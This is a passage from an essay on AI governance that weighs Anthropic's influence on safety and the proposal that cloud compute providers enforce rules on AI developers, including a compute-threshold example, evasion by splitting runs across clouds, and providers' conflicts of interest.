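Anthropic's critics have a stronger argument than the claim that its backers interfere in safety decisions. They can reply that influence helps safety only if a developer is willing to do something its rivals won't, and that it has more to lose by doing so each time it grows. Mowshowitz read the S-1 as saying that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Anthropic therefore has to use its influence mainly through research, example and lobbying. That may still be worth a great deal, particularly if it helps bring about a law that slows everyone, but it is less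 than the 2023 policy promised.

### Could providers enforce safety?

Governments might also put cloud providers' power over developers to good use. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Lennart Heim, Tim Fist, Janet Egan and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use compute providers as intermediaries, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. Providers would protect models from theft, keep records of their largest customers, check some of those customers' claims, and withdraw compute from a developer that broke the rules.

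For billing, a provider already records how many chips a customer rents and for how long, so it could notice a very large training run without reading the developer's data. Suppose a rule applies to any model whose training takes more than 10²⁶ calculations, and each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. A cluster of 20,000 chips would take about 145 days to reach that threshold.

A developer could avoid such a rule by splitting its training across several clouds. If each of four providers ran a quarter of it, each would see a run well below the limit. To detect this, the providers would have to report to a common authority that could add up the figures. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, raised a different problem in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Developers can also improve a model's results by letting it use more compute each time it answers, and a limit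 on training would not cover those gains.

Conflicts of interest are a more serious problem when providers act on their own judgement. Microsoft had a formal part in reviewing OpenAI's models through the Deployment Safety Board, but reportedly skipped the review in India. Elon Musk's statement about reclaiming Anthropic's compute raises the same problem. A provider might also overlook violations by a customer that pays it billions of dollars a year, especially if the provider owns part of that customer.

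Heim and colleagues wanted governments to set the rules, which would leave providers less discretion. A law could specify which test results oblige a provider to suspend a training run, and let the developer appeal to a regulator. It could also require the provider to keep existing services running during the appeal, so that a dispute about a new model didn't cut off hospitals and businesses that use an old one.
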